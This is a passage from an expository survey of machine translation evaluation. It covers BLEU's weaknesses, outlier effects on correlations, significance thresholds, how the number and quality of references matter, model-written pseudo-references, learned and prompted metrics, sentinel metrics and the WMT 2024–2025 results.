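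The other six entries were all statistical systems that had learned from the same translated texts which phrases correspond to each other, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. For the seventh, English speakers who didn't read the Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. It translated one sentence as saying that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference, where a reference had "would boycott". Two judges gave this translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. A competing system left out the boycott and got 3 and 2. Yet the two translations had similar numbers of matches, with 24 and 27 single words and 12 and 10 runs of four words.

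Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared Systran, a program that translated using hand-written rules, with two statistical systems, because one partly human entry proves little about machines. They trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words of European Parliament proceedings per language, and the other on a small part of those proceedings. They chose the smaller system so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that Systran's translations were far better than its BLEU score suggested. The test sentences came from the same proceedings, so the statistical systems had probably learned the parliament's stock phrases, which raise word overlap without necessarily improving the translation.

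The same explanation may account for BLEU's uneven record in WMT's early years. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German was low in most years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because the competing systems included strong rule-based ones, which tended to get low BLEU scores. Few such systems remained by 2016.

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to one system, for comparing systems with similar methods, and for tuning a system's settings until a better metric came along. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for improvements that affect few sentences. For example, if a system drops the word "not" from one sentence out of 200, fixing the error will hardly change its BLEU score, however much it matters to readers.

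### How one bad system can flatter a metric

WMT's organisers long judged metrics by Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores for a group of systems follow a straight line. A single unusual system can dominate this number. Suppose four systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and BLEU scores of 31, 30, 30 and 31. The correlation is exactly zero, so BLEU is of no use for choosing among them. If we add a terrible system that nobody would consider using, with a human score of 40 and a BLEU score of 15, the correlation jumps to 0.99, even though BLEU still doesn't help us choose among the original four.

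Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT data. They counted a system as an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median. They used only human scores for this so that a metric's own mistakes would stay in the data. Then they computed the correlations with and without the outliers.

| Translation direction | Systems, with and without outliers | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
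| English–German | 22, 20 | 0.97, 0.81 | 0.98, 0.88 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11, 10 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | 0.83, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.96 |

For English–German, two weak systems had made BLEU look almost as good as chrF. A different implementation of BLEU did much worse on the same systems, falling from 0.92 to 0.42. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a reference-free metric whose correlation for English–German was 0.92 with the outliers and about zero without them.

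Removing outliers doesn't always lower the correlation. It had little effect for Lithuanian–English, and for Gujarati–English it raised BLEU's correlation, because BLEU had scored the outlier, a weak system, too high. Removing that system hides BLEU's error, so the correlation is worth reporting both with and without outliers.

The 0.99 correlation from the original BLEU paper has a similar weakness. Two of the five translators were people, and each of them scored at least twice as high as any machine. The scores for the three machines alone also fall almost exactly on a line, but three points are too few to establish much.

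Correlations computed over a few similar systems can be misleadingly high or low. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores across the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 across the top four, a group that differs by only one system. Earlier researchers had found low or negative correlations among the best systems and suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translation. Mathur and colleagues found equally erratic correlations among mediocre systems and concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether translation quality was the cause.

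### How large a difference has to be

Developers usually want to know whether the higher-scoring of two systems is better, rather than how closely scores correlate with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues therefore examined all 1,362 pairs of systems that competed in the same translation direction in 2019. For each pair, they checked whether BLEU and the human ratings each showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

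When two systems' BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people still preferred one of the systems in about half of the pairs. When the scores differed significantly by up to 3 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, human judgments showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, this was true of about a quarter of the pairs. Most papers published at the time claimed improvements of 1 or 2 points. chrF made fewer errors than BLEU, but it shared many of them.

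Lavie and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on the 2025 WMT data, for the 14 language pairs with human references. They tested whether the human ratings of each pair of systems differed significantly, then fitted a curve to estimate how likely a significant human difference is for a given difference in BLEU. The estimated probability reached 80% at a difference of 3.0 BLEU points. They also tested whether the BLEU difference itself was significant, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test sentences and recomputing the scores. In this test, a difference of 0.87 points was enough for an 80% probability of significance. The corresponding thresholds for chrF were 2.8 and 0.66 points.

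The thresholds differ because the lower one, 0.87, accounts only for chance in the choice of test sentences. Passing it means that the system with the higher BLEU score would probably still score higher on other sentences of the same kind. A system can pass easily just because it tends to use the same wordings as the reference translators, since that advantage recurs in every sample.

The higher threshold, 3.0, also requires that people see a difference in quality. BLEU's average error may differ between the two systems, so some or all of a 1-point lead may come from wording. Human ratings are also noisy, so a small but real difference in quality may not reach significance. A lead therefore has to be large before it is likely to reflect a difference in quality that shows up in the ratings.

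A longer test set would lower the first threshold, since chance differences in BLEU shrink as sentences are added. More human ratings would make smaller differences in quality significant, which should lower the second threshold somewhat. But neither step would remove a lead that comes from wording alone. The figure of 3.0 is an average over 14 language pairs and many kinds of systems. The required difference in BLEU may be smaller for two versions of one system, whose errors mostly cancel, and considerably larger for two different kinds of system.

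## How the number and quality of references change the score

A system can lose points just because it words a translation differently from the reference. More references should reduce this loss, because they contain more of the acceptable wordings. Better references might help too. Both cost money, and researchers have found that neither reliably makes a metric agree better with human judgments.

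### Pooling, best match and averaging

A metric that uses several references needs a rule for combining the comparisons. BLEU pools the references, and ROUGE-L uses the best match with any single reference. A third option is to average the separate scores.

*Truly Exploring Multiple References for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Qin and Specia, 2015) quotes several human translations of one Chinese sentence, including "The gunman was shot to death by the police", "Police killed the gunman" and "The gunman was shot dead by the police". With these three as references, the table shows the share of each output's pairs of neighbouring words that match under each rule. The first output is a real machine translation that people rated 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, and the second is invented.

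| Output | Pooled | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman is shot dead by police | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Police killed by the police | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Pooling gives the invented sentence its highest score, because "Police killed" comes from one translator and "by the police" from another. Best match gives less credit for such mixtures. But with only three references, the accurate translation scores lower than the invented one under all three rules, since no translator happened to write "gunman is" or "by police".

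### What more references do to a human score

Take the traffic example again, where people give three equally good answers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose that *K* different people each write one reference. Under best match, an answer with share *p* scores 0 only if all *K* references differ from it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A person gives that answer with probability *p*, so adding up over the possible answers gives:

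expected human score = 1 − Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᴷ

With five references, the sum is 0.6 × 0.4⁵ + 0.3 × 0.7⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.12, so the human score is about 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The table compares an ordinary person with the three systems from the earlier example.

| References | Person | Always cars | Always braking | Cars 80%, nonsense 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 2, best match | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
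| 5, best match | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 10, best match | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Any number, averaged | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

With one reference, the system that writes nonsense a fifth of the time scores higher than the person. It scores clearly lower than the person when each answer is scored by its best match among five references. Averaging over the references never corrects the ranking, because each comparison has the same expected score however many there are. Averaging only reduces the noise. On a single question, the score of the system that always says "too many cars" has a standard deviation of 0.49 with one reference and 0.22 when averaged over five.

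When a metric scores an answer against its best-matching reference, adding references raises the scores of rare answers only slowly. It takes 29 references to give the braking explanation a 95% chance of a match, and an answer that one person in a hundred would give needs 299. With five or ten references, a system that gives good but unusual answers still scores far below one that gives the usual answer every time.

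The table also shows why best-match scores from different test sets are hard to compare. The same people score almost twice as high with five references per question as with one. A fair comparison needs the same number of references for every question, drawn at random where more are available. The floor score should use that number too, because an irrelevant text is also more likely to share words with one of the references when there are more of them. If researchers hold out one of five people's answers and score it against the other four, they should also score the systems against four.

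Pooled BLEU scores rise similarly on real data. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) scored human and machine translations of the same Arabic sentences. Against one reference, the human translations scored 40 out of 100 on BLEU and the machine translations 31. Against three, they scored 59 and 43, so the gap widened from 9 points to 16. For Chinese, it widened from 12 to 21. The extra references mostly contained wordings that other competent translators also used, and were less likely to match the machines' mistakes.

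### Billions of translations of one sentence

Dreyer and Marcu thought that metrics such as BLEU failed only because they had too few references. With every correct translation of a sentence available, a program could count the edits needed to turn an output into the nearest one. They built a tool to collect as many of these translations as possible. An annotator lists equivalent phrases, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", then combines the lists into larger phrases and then whole sentences. Ten independent choices with eight options each give about a billion sentences.

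The annotators spent 2 to 2.5 hours on each of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences. Their combined lists produced a median of 21 billion English translations per Arabic sentence. The HyTER score is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves needed to turn the output into one of these translations, divided by that translation's length, so a perfect score is 0.

Even so, these collections missed some good translations. Other professionals had translated the same sentences independently, and their translations differed from the nearest listed one by edits averaging 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were minor, such as an optional "the" or a different spelling of a name.

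Czech results suggest that the number of acceptable translations is much larger still. In *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013) had six translators do similar work on 50 sentences, which produced tens or hundreds of thousands of Czech versions of each. Two translators worked separately on 25 of the sentences, and on average only 4.4% of the versions that either produced appeared in both sets. If each set had been nearly complete, most versions would have appeared in both.

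The billions of references improved some results. HyTER ranked five machine translation systems in the same order as people did, while BLEU and two other metrics did not. Dreyer and Marcu also compared the scores with the number of edits that experienced annotators had made to correct each output. For single sentences translated from Chinese, HyTER's correlation with those edits was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for BLEU with four references and 0.46 for BLEU with one. For single sentences from Arabic, however, BLEU with four references did slightly better than HyTER, at 0.68 to 0.64. When the scores covered 64 Arabic sentences at a time, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.97. Several hours of work per sentence is therefore hard to justify for a score that averages over a whole test set.

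### Giving more weight to shared phrases

Getting more information from existing references is cheaper than collecting new ones. BLEU gives a phrase that all four translators used no more credit than a phrase that only one used. Qin and Specia reasoned that shared phrases are more likely to carry the core meaning of the source, so they gave them more weight.

Their first attempt used only how often a phrase recurred. It worked badly, because the most frequently shared words are ones like "the" and "of". They then gave longer phrases more weight and added a factor for how much the references vary. For a run of *n* words that appears *M* times in *K* references, the weight is:

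weight = (different n-grams / all n-grams) × log(*n* + *M*/*K*)

Across nine systems, the new version raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings of fluency only from 0.702 to 0.709, and lowered its correlation with ratings of accuracy from 0.696 to 0.695. With so few systems, changes this small could easily be due to chance. On single sentences, the new version did worse than ordinary BLEU.

Weighting by agreement had little agreement to use because the references rarely shared the same wording. In one of the two datasets, which had four translations of 878 passages, 92% of the four-word sequences occurred in only one translation and 0.24% occurred in all four. Even if the method worked better, it would further increase the advantage of typical wording.

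### Paraphrased references

The calculation for the traffic example assumes that references are independent, but translators all work from the same source text and tend to follow its word order and phrasing. Linguists call the resulting style translationese. If every reference is written in it, a system that translates phrase by phrase will match the references better than one that writes natural German, and adding more references of the same kind won't change that.

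Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on 1,997 sentences that 22 systems had translated from English into German for WMT in 2019. They commissioned a second human translation and had linguists paraphrase both it and the original reference. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists altered so little that the scores hardly changed, so the final instructions told them to change as much as they could without changing the meaning. In one headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The German reference keeps this order, while one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems, which silence the bells.

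The table shows people's accuracy ratings for each set of references, from 0 to 100, and how closely BLEU's ranking of the systems with that set matched people's ranking. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the share of system pairs that BLEU and people ranked in the same order, minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

| References | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
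| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation of each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated paraphrase of each sentence | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Both translations, pooled | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | – | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | – | 0.75 |

Paraphrasing improved the ranking even though people rated the paraphrases less accurate. Freitag and colleagues suspect that restructured sentences are harder to check against the source, which may have lowered their ratings. Pooling the two translations gave 0.75, slightly worse than the second translation alone. Adding the paraphrases to the pool didn't help either, because most phrases that matched a paraphrase already matched a standard translation.

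The gain from 0.72 to 0.79 is modest. It means that about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems were in the right order. The gain is easier to see among the best systems. With the original reference, BLEU gave its highest score to a system that people ranked fourth. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the top seven in the same order as people did, apart from two ties. The paraphrase also produced much lower scores, so a low score did not mean that the test was poor. The system people ranked first scored 43.6 with the original reference and 15.1 with the paraphrase.

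The standard references and the paraphrases also matched different kinds of phrases. That system's most common four-token match with the standard references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times and mainly shows that the output kept the source's sentence structure. The German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake" was among the most common matches with the paraphrases, and it shows that the system got a fact right.

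Freitag and colleagues then looked at three systems for which BLEU was known to fail. One was trained only on translated texts. The other two were also trained on ordinary German text, which made their output more natural, and people rated them higher, at 86.1 and 87.8 against 84.5. With the original reference, BLEU ranked the first system highest, at 39.4 against 34.6 and 37.9. With the paraphrased reference, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, the same order as the human ratings. These differences are tiny, but a reference set that combined the better paraphrases gave the same order. In WMT's 2018 English–German data, the paraphrase raised BLEU's agreement with human ratings from 0.75 to 0.91. However, the data from both years cover only one language pair and systems that are now old.

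### More references or better ones

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) studied how to spend a fixed budget on references. They used English news sentences with four Czech translations of increasing quality. Two came from ordinary translation agencies, the third from a high-quality agency, and the fourth, the most expensive, from academics who study translation. Using each translation in turn as the reference, they measured how well six metrics agreed with people about which of two outputs for the same sentence was better. Average agreement was 0.129 and 0.141 with the ordinary agencies' translations, 0.154 with the high-quality agency's, and 0.147 with the academics'.

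Avoiding the worst references helped, but the academics' translations were less useful as references than the good agency's. Zouhar and Bojar think this is because the academics deliberately rearranged sentences to avoid translationese, which left fewer matches with outputs that mostly followed the sentence structure of the English source.

This looks like the opposite of the German result, where restructured paraphrases helped, probably because the German study judged whole systems rather than single sentences. A restructured reference matches fewer phrases, so the score of any one sentence depends more on chance. Over 2,000 sentences, these chance differences mostly cancel, and removing an advantage for translationese matters more. The same reasoning may explain why extra references helped in the Czech study. Averaging the scores from all four translations raised agreement to 0.166, higher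 than the best single translation achieved, and taking the best match gave 0.165. In a larger experiment that also used corrected versions of the translations, most of the gain came from the first seven references.

Zouhar and Bojar used their findings to design a procedure that starts with the cheapest kind of reference for every sentence. The remaining money then goes, step by step, towards either adding another reference to a sentence or replacing one with a better one. They advise spending on both quality and number. Mixing references of different quality across the test set did no harm, so the sentences don't all need references from the same agency.

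Using more references per sentence can reduce the total number of translations a test needs, if the test has fewer sentences. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier finding about BLEU that a test of 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each can be comparable to a test of 3,000 sentences with one reference each. The smaller test needs 600 to 1,400 translations instead of 3,000. However, the finding concerns systems that translated phrase by phrase, before neural networks became standard, and a smaller test covers fewer subjects and kinds of error.

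The table gives the correlation that Bojar and colleagues report between BLEU and the human ranking of English–Czech systems from 2011.

| Sentences | References for each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 translation | 0.47 |
| 50 | 4 translations | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1 corrected machine translation | 0.72 |
| 3,003 | 1 translation | 0.69 |
| 3,003 | 4 translations | about 0.74 |

Four references for each of 50 sentences, or 200 translations in all, worked almost as well as one reference for each of 3,003 sentences. Using a single corrected machine translation as the reference worked even better. A person corrects only the errors in a system's output, so most remaining differences between the reference and a similar output are errors rather than alternative wordings. But the reference keeps the original system's word choices, which biases scores toward that system and others like it over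 a different system with equally good wording.

### When the reference is worse than the systems

All these experiments assume that the reference is a good translation. If it contains an error, a system loses points for translating the passage correctly and gains them for repeating the error. This matters more as systems improve, because more of them will correctly translate passages that the reference gets wrong.

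Lavie and colleagues checked whether this showed in the 2025 WMT data, where human raters had scored the references the same way as the systems. The reference ranked first on its own in five language pairs. In three others, it ranked near the middle, at about tenth of 19 for English–Russian, twelfth of 19 for English–Chinese and between ninth and twelfth of 21 for Czech–German. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues compared how well its system rankings agreed with human rankings, on average, in these two groups of language pairs.

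BLEU's agreement was 0.15 lower where the references were weak. The drop was nearly the same for chrF and for BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare neural representations of words. COMET-22, which also uses the source text, dropped by only 0.04. The metrics that gained most were all reference-free, and several small language models used as judges improved by almost 0.2.

The gains show that reference quality can't explain all of the difference between the two groups of language pairs. A judge that never sees the reference can't benefit from a worse one, so the groups must also differ in other ways. For example, small models may know Russian, Chinese and German better than Icelandic or Estonian, which were in the group with strong references. Such differences might have made the drop for BLEU look larger or smaller than the effect of the references alone. A cleaner test would score the same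 outputs against both a strong and a weak reference.

### References written by models

If systems now translate better than some of the people who write references, their output could serve as the reference. Kanojia and colleagues built references this way for WMT in 2026, using seven models and a program that chose among their translations. Their first selection contained fluent Russian in place of Kazakh, so they changed the selection rule. The new rule relied on MetricX, the reference-free metric that had agreed best with people on the previous year's data, and subtracted a penalty of up to three standard deviations when a language detector reported the wrong language. The detector flagged no translation in the final set.

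People later rated these pseudo-references as if they were another system's output. On passages that also had a human translation from scratch, the pseudo-references averaged 78.0 out of 100 and the human translations 83.7. Much of the gap came from which model's translations the program had kept. Those it kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about 2 points of the strongest competing systems, while those from smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points below them. MetricX scores evidently did not reflect this difference, though it was plain to human raters.

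Yet on the same passages, chrF ranked 30 systems about as well with these pseudo-references as with the better human references. This comparison is more direct than the one between groups of language pairs, and it suggests that a somewhat worse reference doesn't necessarily make a ranking worse. But it covers only one metric and the six language pairs that had a human reference. Nobody knows how a human reference would have performed for the other ten pairs, which needed pseudo-references most because they had no human ones.

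A ranking that is good overall can still be unfair to particular systems. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and got the highest chrF score against them, but human raters ranked it eighth. One would expect GPT-5.5 to benefit from being compared with its own text, but this result doesn't prove that it did, because chrF makes other mistakes too.

This advantage can be large. In the traffic example, suppose all the references come from a model that always answers "too many cars". A system with the same habit then scores 1, an ordinary person scores 0.60 and the braking explanation scores 0. A hundred references from that model give the same result as one, because they are all identical. Real models vary their wording more, but several references from one model, or from models trained on similar text, will still cover a narrower range of answers than the same number from independent people.

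Human references can also carry machine habits. The cheapest Czech translations in Zouhar and Bojar's study were largely corrected output from one of the systems under test. Kanojia and colleagues at least published which model produced each of their pseudo-references, so anyone scoring GPT-5.5 can leave out the ones it produced. This removes the most direct advantage, but GPT-5.5 can still benefit from sounding like the other models or from writing in a style that MetricX scores highly.

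## Metrics that compare meaning, and how they rank against word overlap

No practical set of references contains every good wording of a text, so researchers have built metrics that can give a good translation a high score even when its words differ from the reference's. For several years these metrics agreed with human judgments clearly better than word overlap did. In 2025, however, the much simpler chrF beat most of them at scoring single translations. Some of the likely reasons involve how WMT measures agreement with human judgments.

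### Matching words by their vectors

BERTScore uses a neural network to turn each word of an output and a reference into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and the sentence around it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. BERTScore then compares every word of the output with every word of the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

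Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman" and the output is "Officers shot the gunman dead". The similarities below are invented.

| Output word | Police | killed | the | gunman | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| shot | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| gunman | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| dead | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

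Precision is the average of the best match scores for the output's words, 3.9/5 = 0.78. Recall is the same average for the reference's words, 3.3/4 = 0.825. BERTScore combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80. ROUGE-L gives the same output 0.44 because it matches only "the gunman".

YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. If "the" counted for a tenth as much as the other words, precision in the example would fall to 0.75 and recall to 0.80, because the match on "the" would add little to either score. Neither metric learns from human ratings.

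Both metrics give credit for synonyms that word overlap counts as mismatches, but they can still give a high score to a sentence with a small error that changes the meaning. For example, the output might say "The committee did approve the plan" when the reference says "The committee did not approve the plan". If the six shared words each match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" is 0.5, the score is still 0.92.

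### Learning from human ratings

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are learned metrics that each output a single number predicting how people would rate a translation. The table lists the versions described in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024).

| Metric | Input besides the output | Ratings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | reference | WMT 2015–2019, plus synthetic examples |
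| COMET-22 | source and reference | WMT 2017–2019, plus another rated collection |
| CometKiwi | source | the same as COMET-22 |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | WMT 2015–2022, plus synthetic examples |

BLEURT processes the output and the reference together, whereas COMET computes separate vectors for the source, output and reference and derives the score from all three. MetricX-24's synthetic examples include fluent translations unrelated to the source and translations that omit parts of it.

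Training can teach a metric which differences matter. Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Compared word by word, this is close to a correct translation, because "Spanish" and "Italian" occur in similar contexts. But raters give such translations low marks, and a trained metric can learn to do the same. It can also learn that raters accept a freer version, such as "Italian isn't a language we speak". A metric that also receives the source can give credit for details that the reference left out.

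According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, trained metrics generalise poorly to languages and subjects missing from their training data.

### Asking a language model for a score

A general-purpose language model can score translations without being trained on ratings. Lavie and colleagues gave twelve such models the source, the translation and a written instruction, and asked for a score. Other designs break the scoring into steps. The 2024 version of GEMBA has the model list the errors before it chooses a score, and TASER uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with or without a reference.

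A prompted language model can accept any translation that the instructions allow. For its 2026 test, WMT supplied the instructions that the translation systems had received, including how formal a text should be. If they allow informal text, the model can accept an informal translation that shares few words with a formal reference. BERTScore and COMET-22 have no input for these instructions.

The models do not have to be large. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. These models agreed with human rankings of whole systems better than traditional neural metrics did.

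These metrics all use different scales. Lavie and colleagues found that human ratings are likely to confirm a lead only once it reaches about 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.014 for BERTScore, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 points for GPT-4.1. A COMET-22 lead of 0.02 is therefore substantial, although it looks negligible.

### Soft pairwise accuracy, and pairwise accuracy with ties

Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy to test how well a metric ranks whole systems. Plain pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. Freitag and colleagues point out that when two systems are about equally good, their order in the human ratings is nearly random, so the metric gains or loses a point on this measure by luck.

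Soft pairwise accuracy replaces the order with a p-value. For systems A and B, this value is close to 0 if the scores clearly favour A, close to 1 if they clearly favour B, and near 0.5 if there is little between them. The metric's credit for the pair is:

credit = 1 − | p from human ratings − p from the metric |

The final score is the average over all pairs. Suppose that for one pair the human ratings give 0.45 and the metric gives 0.55. They favour different systems, so plain accuracy gives no credit, but both preferences are weak, so the soft version gives 0.90. If the ratings clearly favour A, at 0.02, and the metric clearly favours B, at 0.98, the soft version gives only 0.04.

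For single segments, WMT used pairwise accuracy with ties in 2024 and 2025. Raters either prefer one of two translations of the same source or score them equally, and the metric is right if it gives the same result. Most metrics output long decimals that are almost never equal. The procedure therefore treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than some threshold, and chooses for each metric the threshold that gives it the highest accuracy. Here is an invented case with three translations of one sentence:

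| | A | B | C | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90 | 80 | 80 | – |
| Trained metric | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompted model | 85 | 85 | 80 | 1 of 3 |

With a threshold of 0.02, the trained metric's scores for B and C count as a tie, which matches the raters. The prompted model gave both A and B 85, and no threshold can separate them, because a threshold only turns small differences into ties.

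The two measures have different floors. WMT includes a control metric that scores a translation from the source text alone, so every translation of the same source gets the same score. This control gets about 0.51 on systems. On segments it produces only ties, so its accuracy is the share of pairs that the raters tied. In the 2024 data, that share was 0.43 for English–German and 0.68 for English–Spanish.

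### Trained metrics take the lead

The title of the results paper for WMT's 2022 test of metrics advised researchers to stop using BLEU. Two years later, Freitag and colleagues tested 26 metrics on translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, and trained metrics were again ahead. Averaged over the system and segment levels and all three directions, MetricX-24 scored 0.721 and COMET-22 scored 0.688, compared with 0.630 for YiSi-1, 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

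The segment scores contributed little to this ranking for Spanish. Raters had tied 68% of the pairs, so all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689. Over the three directions, BLEU averaged 0.515 on segments, almost the same as the control that never receives the translation.

### Sentinel metrics and the shortcuts they reveal

That control is one of three sentinel metrics in the 2024 test. Each is a network that learns from human ratings, as COMET does, but with essential information withheld. One receives only the source, another only the reference, and the third only the output. None of them can check whether a translation is correct, so if one does well, something is wrong with the test.

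The output-only sentinel averaged 0.650 overall, higher than YiSi-1, BERTScore, chrF and BLEU, which all compare the output with a reference. Its average was also slightly higher than the 0.640 of CometKiwi, which receives the source. On English–German segments, it scored 0.517, higher than COMET-22's 0.482.

Suppose a leaflet gives a dose of 5 mg and a fluent translation changes it to 50 mg. The output-only sentinel has no way to detect the error. It probably relies on grammar, style and natural phrasing, which works because systems that write well also tend to translate accurately. The result shows that a network can learn to predict ratings fairly well without comparing meanings, so high agreement with raters is weak evidence that a trained metric compares them. It doesn't prove that COMET uses the same shortcut.

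The original measure made the shortcut of scoring only the output look better than it was. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) re-evaluated the metrics on the 2024 English–German data with a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson. For each pair of translations of the same source, it takes the difference between the raters' scores and the difference between the metric's scores, then computes Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences, pooled across all sources. A pair that raters put 20 points apart therefore counts much more than a pair they put one point apart. With this measure, the output-only sentinel fell from sixth place to sixteenth, while COMET-22 rose from eleventh to seventh.

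To find out why, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each category of error that detected every error of that kind and no others. Under pairwise accuracy with ties, a detector's score correlated more with how often its errors occurred (0.66) than with how seriously raters took them (0.30). Under the new measure, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.74. Style errors are common but seldom serious, so a metric that catches only those loses most of its advantage under the new measure.

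WMT compares only translations of the same source because a metric can otherwise gain credit just for distinguishing easy texts from hard ones. When Dilanni and Deutsch correlated the raw scores of all translations at once, the source-only sentinel had a correlation of 0.262 for this reason, compared with 0.142 for chrF.

### The reversal in 2025

The 2025 results looked very different from those of 2024. The table shows average scores for three translation directions in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Only the order of the metrics can be compared between years, not their scores. For MetricX and GEMBA, the table uses each year's version.

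| Metric | Systems, 2024 | Segments, 2024 | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.734 | 0.525 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.712 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.663 | 0.515 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.823 | 0.554 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX, with reference | 0.857 | 0.585 | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
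| GEMBA | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.739 | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.193 |

On segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three metrics, and even BLEU beat COMET-22. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems, but on segments it did slightly worse than the sentinel that receives only the output. The gaps among the reference-based metrics are small. YiSi-1 got about two more pairs right in every hundred than COMET-22, but about seven more than GPT-4.1.

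Prompted models can do well on segments. TASER scored 0.549 with a reference, close to the leaders, and 0.499 without one. GPT-4.1 also had no reference, which probably explains part of why it scored lower.

### Which explanations hold up

Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest several possible causes. The source texts were harder, because a program had selected them for difficulty. The segments were long paragraphs, so there were fewer of them. There were also more languages, and the quality of the translations varied more.

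Longer text alone probably doesn't eliminate neural metrics' lead over word overlap. In the 2024 test, segments from English speech transcripts averaged six sentences each, and Freitag and colleagues found that neural metrics still ranked ahead of word overlap on speech, as they did on every other type of text.

The smaller number of segments can't be the main cause either. English–Chinese and English–Russian each had about 200 rated texts in 2025, while the three 2024 directions each had between 486 and 622 rated segments. A smaller sample makes the results noisier, but the noise is as likely to help COMET-22 as chrF. Significance tests, which account for this noise, still put YiSi-1, chrF and COMET-22 in separate groups.

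There is better evidence that the new languages hurt trained metrics. In 2024 the prompted metric GEMBA ranked English–German systems less accurately than the trained metric COMET-22 (0.793 against 0.879), but it did better for Spanish (0.838 against 0.778) and Japanese–Chinese (0.908 against 0.813). Freitag and colleagues note that those two directions were new, so trained metrics had no earlier ratings to learn from. Many directions were also new in 2025, but the texts and the rating method changed that year too, so the effect of the languages remains unproved. The lack of earlier ratings also cannot explain why prompted models did badly on segments, since most of them were not trained on ratings.

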